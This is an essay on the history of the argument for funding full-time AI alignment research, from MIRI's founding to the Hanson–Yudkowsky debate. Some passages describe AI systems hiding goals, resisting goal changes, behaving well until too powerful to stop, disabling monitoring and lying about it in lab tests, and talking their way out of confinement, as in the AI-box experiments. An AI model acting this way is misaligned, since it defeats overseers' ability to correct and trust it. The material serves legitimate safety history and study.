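# Leaving the Control of Superintelligent AI to Full-Time Researchers: The Argument and the Community Built on It, 2000–2026

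## The control problem and the people it could be left to

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and strategy. Nobody has yet built one. The control problem is how to ensure that such a system does what people intend and does not cause a disaster. Much of the work on it is now called alignment.

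In the 2000s a few people began to argue that humanity should pay some people to work full-time on controlling superintelligent AI, years before anyone could build it, while everyone else did other things. Societies often leave problems to specialists in this way, as drivers rely on engineers to make bridges safe. But engineers learned to build bridges partly from collapses, and the people who wanted full-time work on superintelligence feared that the first serious failure might leave humanity no chance to learn from it.

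### Why control might be hard

The goal an AI system pursues may differ from the one its builders intended. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though nothing in the factory has malfunctioned. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

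Modern AI adds a difficulty because developers mostly do not write down a system's goals. They train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and find out afterwards what it has learned. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so the researchers could not have told from the training scores which of the two they had taught.

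A game agent with the wrong goal is harmless, but in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained why a superintelligence with the wrong goal might not be. They wrote for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to work on powerful AI. They worried that a superintelligence might be indifferent to humans, and dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion like those in films. Humans need energy and other scarce resources to survive, and a system powerful enough to harvest most of these resources might use them for something else.

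People might not be able to notice and correct the mistake, because the AI could have reason to hide its goal and resist changes to it. An example in the same paper helps explain why, although it was meant to be hopeful. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would likely refuse it, because he would judge the result by his current values. Yudkowsky and colleagues reasoned that an AI with good goals should likewise keep them even while rewriting its own code. But the argument does not require the goals to be good, so a system bent on making bottles would have the same reason to refuse a change of goal. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop, as the paper itself notes. If that is right, good behaviour during testing is rather weak evidence that a system's goals are good.

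An off switch does not settle the matter either. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1970 that the machine could recommend who should operate it, choose well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) reprints the passage. Wiener objected that even a machine without cunning may be so fast that people with a working switch do not know they should use it until too late. He compared its owners to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of what position he is in.

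These arguments describe what a very capable system with a fixed goal would do. Real systems may not be like that, and some experts think they never will be. The experimental evidence is partial. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open research problems, treats such results as evidence about particular component abilities, but not as evidence that current systems could bring about a full loss of control.

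### Why a failure might not be repairable

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Under that definition, people have lost control when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper adds that even when regaining control is impossible, humanity might survive in a marginal position. The case for working on the problem in advance therefore requires only that the loss of control be permanent, not that it cause extinction.

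The usual reason given for expecting no second attempt is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a system that does it better than people can build a better designer, which can build a better one again. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that each improvement makes the next easier to find, but that the easiest improvements come first, so returns may shrink. They admitted that the speed was hard to estimate but expected it to be high, partly because there might be a glut of hardware on which to run many fast copies by the time anyone had the right software. In that case, superintelligence could arrive before researchers and policymakers had time to prepare for it.

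Much depends on this estimate, and not everyone shares it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also from 2026, predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A slow loss would give people more warning and more chances to intervene, though they might not take them. The Singapore Consensus counts passively ceding control as a form of losing it, and switching AI off would be very disruptive for a country that could no longer run its banks or ministries without it.

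### Three ways to leave it to someone else

Almost everyone who accepts that the control problem is real will still leave it to someone else, which this report calls deferral. They can leave it to specialists who start now, to researchers in a later decade who will know more, or to AI systems. Each choice is a bet about how much time there is, who can do the work, and whether anyone else can tell if it has been done properly.

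Deferring to specialists now assumes that useful work can begin before superintelligent AI exists. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason to think so, called serial depth, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and if research also comes in stages, hiring many people in the final year cannot make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. Deferring also assumes that a fairly small number of people can do the necessary work, so that everyone else can contribute money or nothing.

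The assumption about checking seems to me the weakest of the three if an outsider must rely on it, because nobody can test a control method on a superintelligence that does not exist.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for something close to proof about an AI's goals. They wrote that inspecting the chess program Deep Blue cannot show that it will beat Kasparov, but might show that it searches for winning positions and avoids losing ones. Other people could verify a guarantee of that kind. Without one, donors and the public have to judge the specialists by their reputation and their papers.

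Leaving the problem to later researchers is a bet that AI will advance slowly. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a world in which AI takes fifty years to get from average human ability to well beyond it. People would have decades to work with the machines as equals and to test and retest their programming. Planning today would then have little point, since people in 2070 would have far more to plan with. Ord calls the handicap of working early nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may learn afterwards that it was the wrong kind, or that others would have done the work anyway. Even the Singularity Institute acknowledged in its paper that learning how to reduce the risk would get easier as advanced AI came closer.

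Later researchers would also find it much easier to show others that their methods work, because they would have real systems to test. Leaving the problem to them is a bet that there will be enough time between the first systems worth testing and the first that nobody can control. It also requires someone to have trained those researchers, which was central to the case for starting early that Yudkowsky and others made in the 2000s.

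People who expect to have too little time and too few researchers bet on deferring to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, describes the full form of this approach, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The post recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability for the job, since more capable ones are probably harder to align. It also warns that doing this in a rush "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be highly preferable.

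Checking is hardest here because the work includes open-ended and partly philosophical questions, and Redwood Research itself says humans cannot effectively check the answers. People would be relying on AI systems to judge whether AI systems are reliable. Redwood Research hopes the first systems will only need to be good enough to make the next ones more trustworthy, but it concedes that nobody knows how easy it is to reach that starting point.

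A fourth option is to postpone the technology. This would allow more time without settling who should use it, so it can be combined with any of the three kinds of deferral. But postponement works only if everyone able to build the machine holds back, whereas a few researchers can start work without anyone's permission. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought postponement hopeless because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban would merely ensure that someone else gets there first. Yudkowsky and colleagues also expected a restrictive treaty to be difficult to enforce, and they did not want to lose the benefits of safe AI. Their pessimism about stopping did a lot to make research look like the main option left.

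### The warnings before 2000

The worry was old by then. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser records. In another remark that year, which Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by cutting their power at strategic moments, but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled. Wiener's article appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960.

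Good set out the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the text that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good calls such a machine, in the passage that Vinge quotes, the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was expecting the machine to supply the solution to the control problem, and so was proposing deferral to AI systems about sixty years before Redwood Research's post. He was more open about this in 1982, when he said that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, so one approach was to build the machine first and then ask it.

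In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He did not believe that confining it would work. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Half a minute for the masters would be about a year for the prisoner, who over some years could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

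None of these men was employed to work on the control problem. Wiener and Vinge were professors of mathematics, Good was a statistician, and each wrote about it alongside other work. In 1970 Good asked for somebody to start an association to consider it, and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. *Timeline of AI safety*, a detailed chronology of the field, lists no organisation devoted to the subject before the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The chronology may have missed a small group or a lone academic with a grant, but it suggests that about half a century passed between Turing's warning and the first paid work on the problem, and that publishing the argument, even in *Science*, was not enough to get anyone hired.

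Many of the people who later did or funded this work came from two overlapping movements. One was the rationalist community, which gathered first around Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and then around LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on Hanson's blog. Its members wanted to reason better by learning about common biases and treating beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in. Many of them were concerned about AI, as was Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute.

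Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. It was still new in 2013, when its connections with work on AI risk were growing stronger, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Its members compare causes that most donors never weigh against each other, such as global poverty and the prevention of human extinction, and some concluded that it was worth giving money or a career to a large risk that very few people were working on.

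## 2000–2005: The first institute, and its turn from building AI to making it safe

The first organisation known to have paid people to work on the control problem began by trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided its first funding. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on a mailing list for Extropians, who hoped technology would free humans from ageing and other biological limits.

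The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a review of its strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that it was founded to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral.

### The plan to finish by 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human, and added that 2005 would be better. He wanted to reach it by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and sets off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself.

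He was in a hurry to build AI because of nanotechnology. He expected machines that could build things molecule by molecule to arrive in about 2010, and thought weapons made with them might kill everyone soon afterwards. He expected AI to take until about 2020 at the existing rate of progress. The forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early estimate in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. That was why he was not "being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

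Both dates were guesses. If they had been right, a risky AI might have been better than none. But he had expected the war by 2015, and that year passed without any such weapons, so anyone who had rushed to build a dangerous AI to beat that deadline would have taken the risk for nothing.

Yudkowsky did not think one team could write a whole mind, so he planned to release the AI's core, called Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare, as open-source software. He expected companies to use the tools to make programming cheaper, an industry to grow up around them, and outsiders to do far more work than the institute could pay for. The institute itself could start small. His best guess was that it needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He also sketched what larger sums would buy, and admitted that his figures might be off by a factor of ten or more.

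| Money available | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000–$12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit with a board and no income |
| $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist and central offices |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Enough to reach the Singularity, perhaps ahead of nanotechnology |

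He was already arguing that humanity should pay a few people to work full-time on superintelligence, though at that point the job was to build it. He reasoned that as technology improves, fewer people are needed to keep everyone fed and housed, and society can put the rest to work on a common project instead of leaving them unemployed or giving them needless paperwork. He considered creating an AI as legitimate a job as running the factories. He saw unpaid sacrifice as a last resort because it saves money by using up people's willpower.

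Yudkowsky also wanted these few people to be hard to overrule. He most feared a board of directors that would lose its nerve when the AI was nearly ready, or insist on something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He considered the choice of the AI's goals an engineering question for the engineers to settle. If the board interfered, they could take the code and leave. About three years later, he concluded that his early design would have killed everyone. In that case, the nervous board would have been right, and his plan would have let the engineers override it.

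### Fewer people, and better ones

Yudkowsky dropped much of this plan soon after the institute opened. In May 2000 he had announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a 180-kilobyte guide to building a seed AI, declaring that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Based on this theory, he decided that a private team might manage without an AI industry, and in September he marked large parts of the plan obsolete. The same month, in a message headed *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, he guessed that the whole project would cost less than a typical large corporation had spent on the year-2000 computer bug, but added that he could be "big-time wrong". By January 2001, in an exchange headed *What's in store for 2008?*, he was telling a mailing list that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of networked computers. Another member asked where he had written this up,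 and where the funding and staffing plan was.

That July, Yudkowsky answered questions about the institute and explained why open source no longer suited the project. Volunteers, he said, are best at rebuilding something that people already understand. They also want running code that does something impressive, and an AI might need a great deal of work before it did anything at all. He thought only a very close-knit team could develop it in its early phases. In another reply, he said he expected the work to require continuous creativity and deep understanding from every member, with part-time volunteers handling at most some isolated piece. Over eighteen months, he had gone from seeing the project as a job for a whole industry to seeing it as one for a few exceptional people, because of a theory of AI that nobody had yet tested in a working program.

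Development of the Flare programming language continued after the plan it belonged to had ended. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Dmitriy Myshkin began leading the work in July 2001 and that the institute cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky had hoped that a language anyone could extend would eventually lead to a compiler able to improve itself. Programmers who later looked at the designs found one or two interesting ideas but considered the scheme far too large for a small team.

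### Friendliness as a precaution

The founders did give some thought to the AI's goals. According to Timelines, the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI then meant a powerful AI built to have goals that are good for humans. In April 2001 the institute obtained tax-exempt status, which let it take deductible donations. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from the nanotechnology nonprofit Foresight Institute, reported that the new charity was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

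The book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) followed in June. It described a mental architecture meant to make an AI benevolent, and examined how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's and how far its designers could choose those differences. It also covered failures that still worry researchers, including wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward instead of doing its task, and the "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve.

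In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of a series of autobiographical posts from 2008, Yudkowsky explained why people who expected intelligence to bring morality had still published so much about how to build morality in. Friendly AI was at first his contingency plan, in case a superintelligence did not find the right goals by itself. Having a fallback made it easier for him to doubt his original belief, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

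### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The original belief rested on a 1997 argument that Yudkowsky disowned in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument was roughly that people should build a superintelligence whether or not anything is really good. If some things are, the superintelligence will be clever enough to discover them and will act accordingly. If nothing is, a world in which it kills everyone is no worse than the present one.

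Both halves are weak. A mind may understand what is good and have no wish to pursue it, as a fraudster understands honesty. Some philosophers hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, which would support the first half, but that view is disputed and a lot would depend on its being right. As for the second half, people have plenty to lose, because they care whether they and their children live, even if it makes no difference to the universe.

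Yudkowsky gave up the belief slowly. He admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time found new reasons for much the same strategy. In 2002 he posted a draft paper on general intelligence online, and a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether the AI it described was too similar to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably could not build a truly alien mind, because they would not understand it.

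He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his view. The story involved a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without any thinking. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection produce very unlikely outcomes, and with this third example he saw what they had in common. All three were what he called optimization processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

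An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the results of actions and a utility function that scores those results. The same machinery works with any utility function, so a very capable system could steer the world towards anything, however worthless. When Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design with this in mind, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

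In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He had earlier answered calls for caution by pointing out that careless rivals would get there first. He now saw that being the most careful of several projects would save nobody if the careful project also got it wrong. Other AI researchers gave credit for code, or at least for being ready to write some once funding came, and he thought that anyone who admitted to being unready lost status at once. Because the institute lived on donations, it had reason to worry about losing status.

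Yudkowsky wrote these posts from memory some six years later, as a lesson in how to admit a mistake, and warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the last step in 2003, and MIRI dates the whole turn to 2000–2003. But the outline fits the documents of the time, and on his website Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

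### A handful of people in Silicon Valley

When *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* first appeared, a reader asked how far Yudkowsky had backtracked once he saw how dangerous the project was. Judging by what the institute did next, he had not backtracked far. He stopped rushing to write code but still intended to build the AI.

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and the far future, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality, which he later wrote as blog posts. His call for recruits, *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, set a standard so high that readers were still discussing it years later. The reason was that if one error in an AI's goals can kill everyone, a merely competent programmer is dangerous. But this left the institute looking for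 very rare people, with no finished theory to give any it found.

Others in the same circle also preferred a small team. In September 2005, Justin Corwin forwarded a discussion to SL4 from another mailing list, whose members called themselves seed AI wannabes. One of them, Michael Wilson, wanted a single theorist who had studied the failures of earlier researchers, and doubted that a large team of programmers would be much use.

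Yudkowsky informally tested Vinge's worry about confinement by playing an AI locked in a box and trying to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Timelines lists two such experiments in 2002 and a third in August 2005, and all three gatekeepers released him. The third was Carl Shulman, who later wrote the 2010 paper on catastrophic risks with him. Three people from one small circle are a weak sample, but they were persuaded by a human, not by a more intelligent AI.

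The institute also had to decide what a Friendly AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had grown closer together. He joked that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but according to a note in the text, the insight took two days. The theory was changing too fast for anyone to sensibly start coding from it, which was more or less what he had concluded in 2002.

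The institute relied on volunteers, despite Yudkowsky's earlier doubts about unpaid work, and in September 2002 it appointed a volunteer to coordinate them. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov became advocacy director a month later. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Yudkowsky had always expected to find rich supporters. That year its staff gave talks at Stanford and elsewhere on AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

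Money was still short. In December 2005 the investor Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and by February other donors had given the full amount. Yudkowsky had thought in 2000 that $100,000 would be enough to get started.

The institute still described its purpose on its tax forms in the same words it had used at its founding. But Friendliness, which had begun as a precaution, was now the problem the institute had to solve before anyone wrote the AI. The institute's few staff intended to solve it and then build the AI themselves.

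## 2006–2008: The argument for training researchers before they are needed

In 2006 Yudkowsky argued that somebody should pay young scientists to study Friendly AI full-time, years before anyone needed the results. He made the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on worldwide disasters (Yudkowsky, 2008). The draft is dated 31 August 2006.

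The version that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) printed in *Global Catastrophic Risks* lacks the passages on training and grants. It warns that Friendly AI needs years of groundwork, but not that researchers would need years of study before they could do it. Readers could find that part of the argument only in the longer draft on Yudkowsky's website.

### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

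1. Much of the knowledge that Friendly AI requires already exists, in pieces, in several different disciplines.
2. No curriculum joins the pieces, so no large group of researchers is ready to use them.
3. Nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort.
4. Dangerous AI may arrive suddenly, without a long warning.
5. So the people who could make progress must start training full-time years before the need is urgent.

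The disciplines Yudkowsky listed were decision theory, probability theory, information theory, cognitive psychology, evolutionary psychology, evolutionary biology and AI itself. He recommended evolutionary biology as practice in not expecting an AI to think like a person. Biologists before the 1960s often predicted what natural selection would do by imagining what they would do in its place, and got it wrong.

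Yudkowsky also wrote that AI researchers did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem. When he searched the literature, he found mostly short, non-technical papers whose only major shared reference was Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He knew of one notable exception, Russell and Norvig's widely used AI textbook, which discussed the intelligence explosion and called for research soon.

Yudkowsky took the ten years from a rule he credited to a 1981 book by the psychologist John Hayes. His example was Mozart, who began composing symphonies at four and took another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. Yudkowsky added that learning the subject himself had made him worry more.

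To show how AI might arrive suddenly, Yudkowsky told the story of the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team was stacking graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court. The reaction depended on how many further fissions each fission set off on average. Below one, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes. The physicists had added material gradually, but the reaction went from dying out to growing exponentially once the average passed one.

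Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might have a threshold like the one in Fermi's nuclear pile. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all and then the process stops. At 1.0006, it can keep growing. The analogy shows that steady work can have an abrupt result, though not that AI research will. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass its threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, but nobody could make such a calculation for AI.

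Yudkowsky thought cheaper computers made waiting even riskier. They let people build AI by brute force with less understanding of how it works, but he saw no reason they would make it easier to give the AI good goals.

### Why a few people might be enough

Training a few specialists makes sense only if a few specialists can solve the problem. Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

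- A local strategy needs one group with enough will, talent and money to complete a specific task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector or small group can ruin it.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed but take decades, and he advised people not to attempt one unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it. He also warned that history books mostly cover movements that had some effect. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing politics around the world.

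Whether an easier plan can solve the problem depends on what AI systems are able to do. A majoritarian strategy could work if the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones. Researchers would copy one another's successes, and governments could require them to report their safety measures or penalise those whose systems do damage.

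Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI past some threshold would decide the outcome for everyone. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses the lead to disable the rival's research. The winner can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, or stop a hostile AI from appearing if it is Friendly. It would therefore be enough for one group to build a Friendly AI first, while persuading nearly every developer to be careful could still fail because a careless one might finish first. For this reason he preferred a few well-funded specialists to a mass movement.

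The same reasoning counted against stopping AI. Yudkowsky argued that slowing a dangerous technology would require most people to cooperate, which is difficult, and that halting it would require everyone to cooperate, which is usually impossible. He and others later called for a halt anyway.

Showing that one group could succeed does not show that donors should pay researchers. Researchers who solve the problem in theory still have to get their solution into the first powerful AI. They can either build that AI themselves, before much richer competitors do, or persuade whoever builds it to use their solution, which involves some of the same politics that made majoritarian strategies so hard.

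Yudkowsky still preferred to build a Friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and described the mission as "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could work out the theory and to raise enough money to fund them. A commenter quoted in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* later argued that trying to build a Friendly AI and publicising the danger were somewhat separate decisions. Training researchers was also a separate decision, and a donor could support it without wanting the institute to build anything.

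### Grants, but no Manhattan Project

Yudkowsky wanted "unproven brilliant young scientists" who had become interested in Friendly AI on their own to be able to apply for multi-year grants and study it full-time, because a one-year grant would not get anyone far into ten years of learning. He thought this needed considerably more money than the subject was getting, but he did not want it all at once.

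If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars tomorrow, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. They had shown no curiosity about the problem before someone offered to pay them, so he did not believe they would be genuinely interested afterwards. He expected "a mess of false solutions", and thought a Manhattan Project would have the same effect. He had used the same sum as an example of what a local strategy might raise, but the two remarks are compatible if the money arrives no faster than people can learn to use it.

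Yudkowsky's test of sincerity was flawed because scientists could not have been curious about a problem they had never heard of, and he himself said that Friendly AI was missing from their field's view of its subject. Funders who paid only those who had already found the problem would mostly have been choosing from the readers of a few mailing lists. Still, his worry about false solutions was reasonable. Researchers had no systems to test their ideas on, so a foundation would have struggled to tell the good proposals from the relabelled ones, and a thousand bad papers could have made the subject look disreputable to the scientists whose help was most needed.

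### Two reasons for waiting

Some people agreed that Friendly AI mattered but thought scientists knew too little to begin work on it. If they were right, early researchers would fail or produce nonsense. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously and gave two answers.

Yudkowsky first asked how long the objector had studied the question. He argued that nobody can say what science does not know, because there is too much science for any one person to learn. This reply works against a casual critic, but not against someone who has worked on AI for thirty years and reaches the same conclusion. It also applies equally to Yudkowsky's own confidence that the knowledge already existed.

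His other answer was that the work is needed even if nobody is ready for it yet. If nobody can make progress, people should find out how to change that as quickly as possible, because their lack of preparation will not delay the danger. This answer is more convincing, but it supports a different kind of work, such as writing textbooks, improving basic theory and studying for a few years. Someone might fund that work without expecting it to produce a design for a Friendly AI.

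Others hoped to leave the problem to humans with enhanced intelligence. Yudkowsky had considered working on enhancement at the start of his career, but decided that it would probably come too late. In the most ambitious version, engineers would scan a brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade it. They would need more computing power than the brain has and a detailed understanding of how the brain works. By the time they had both, he thought, someone would probably have built an AI. He compared upgrading a brain to making a 747 by enlarging a bird, which would be harder than building the aeroplane from scratch.

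Modest biological enhancement would not help much either. A drug that raised an average person's IQ to 140 would not make them smarter than the smartest people already alive, so it might be quicker to recruit one of those people. More radical changes could drive people insane, and he feared that regulators would not approve the experiments. The enhanced people would also need years to learn the subject, as even geniuses do.

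Yudkowsky was not very confident about any of this, and said he might switch jobs if someone found a safe and powerful enhancement technique. But he would not stop working on Friendly AI in the hope of one, because waiting could be fatal if AI came first, and his work would have done no harm if enhancement did. He thought deliberately not working on Friendly AI would rarely help. One reason it might is that the work also teaches people how to build AI with bad goals, though it is hard to know how much weight that deserves.

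### How early is early enough?

An invented example shows how the premises turn into dates:

latest start = arrival date − training time − research time

Suppose training takes 10 years, as the rule suggests, and the trained people then need 15 years to solve the problem. The 15 is illustrative, since Yudkowsky wrote only that firm foundations take years.

| Dangerous AI arrives | Training | Research | Latest start | Premise that matters most |
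|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 10 years | 15 years | 2015 | Outstanding work takes ten years of effort |
| 2030 | 10 years | 15 years | 2005 | AI may arrive early and without warning |
| 2040 | 3 years | 15 years | 2022 | No existing group is nearly ready; this result assumes one is |
| 2040 | 10 years | 5 years | 2025 | Much of the necessary knowledge already exists |

If AI arrived in 2040, a donor reading the draft in 2006 had nine years before the work had to start, and could reasonably have spent the money on something else for a while. If it arrived in 2030, the latest start date had passed a year before Yudkowsky finished writing. The urgency in 2006 came largely from the chance that AI would arrive sooner than most people expected. A donor could take that chance seriously without thinking it likely, because starting too early would waste some salaries and work, while starting too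 late might mean losing everything.

The formula also assumes that people finish training before they begin research, but doctoral students do both at once. If the last five years of training are also the first five years of research, training for a 2040 arrival would start in 2020 instead of 2015.

### Doubts about the ten years

The ten-year rule describes people who became outstanding. Their careers show how long they took, but not whether anyone could have done it faster with better teaching, or whether ten years of effort would make most people outstanding. Mozart is an odd example to use when planning the training of graduate students, because he started at four and spent some of those thirteen years growing up.

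The rule also gives little guidance on when to start counting the years. Fermi's reactor ran four years after the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938. None of its builders had ten years of experience with reactors, but most of what they had learned in many years of physics carried over. If mathematicians or computer scientists can move into Friendly AI as easily, a few years may be enough.

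Yudkowsky would presumably reply that Friendly AI had no parent science as solid as nuclear physics. His own career gives him some support, since he took about six years to see what was wrong with his 1997 design. But he largely worked alone, and a student who could read about his mistake would not need six years to avoid it. Good teaching could therefore shorten the training, which is a reason to pay a few people early to write the curriculum, even if most researchers can join later.

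Training people so far ahead also makes it hard to know what to teach them. Yudkowsky considered neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, unsuited to Friendly AI because nobody could see how they made their decisions. He feared that researchers would end up with powerful public techniques that nobody could make Friendly without redoing three decades of work. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks. He was right to worry about them, but a student who had spent ten years on the subjects in his list would still have had much to learn about how they work.

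### Hanson's case for gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, which became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve its other tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to suddenly expand and dominate most of the world's industries once its costs are low enough. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a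 mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team never came close to taking over anything, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and its members dispersed.

Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so he did not think Engelbart had missed some vital idea. Competitors also learn from each other, especially when they share standards, which makes it harder for one to stay far ahead. Hanson thought this was mainly why farming and industry had less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others.

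Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how directly a competitor's output improves the competitor. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but the people kept the same brains. An AI could add hardware to its own mind and redesign its own software. Hanson replied that economists already have models of products that improve, and that AIs could buy and sell better parts for their minds like anything else. Their disagreement was over how much difference such parts would make.

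Yudkowsky also argued from the wide range of possible speeds. He reasoned that if an AI on two-gigahertz processors takes off at all, it will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential steps or more than 10^19, because the range in between is fairly narrow. At that processor speed, 10^15 steps take less than a week and 10^19 take more than a century. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, which seems fair. It works only if people know so little that they should spread their guesses over every order of magnitude, but Hanson's examples are evidence about which speeds are more likely.

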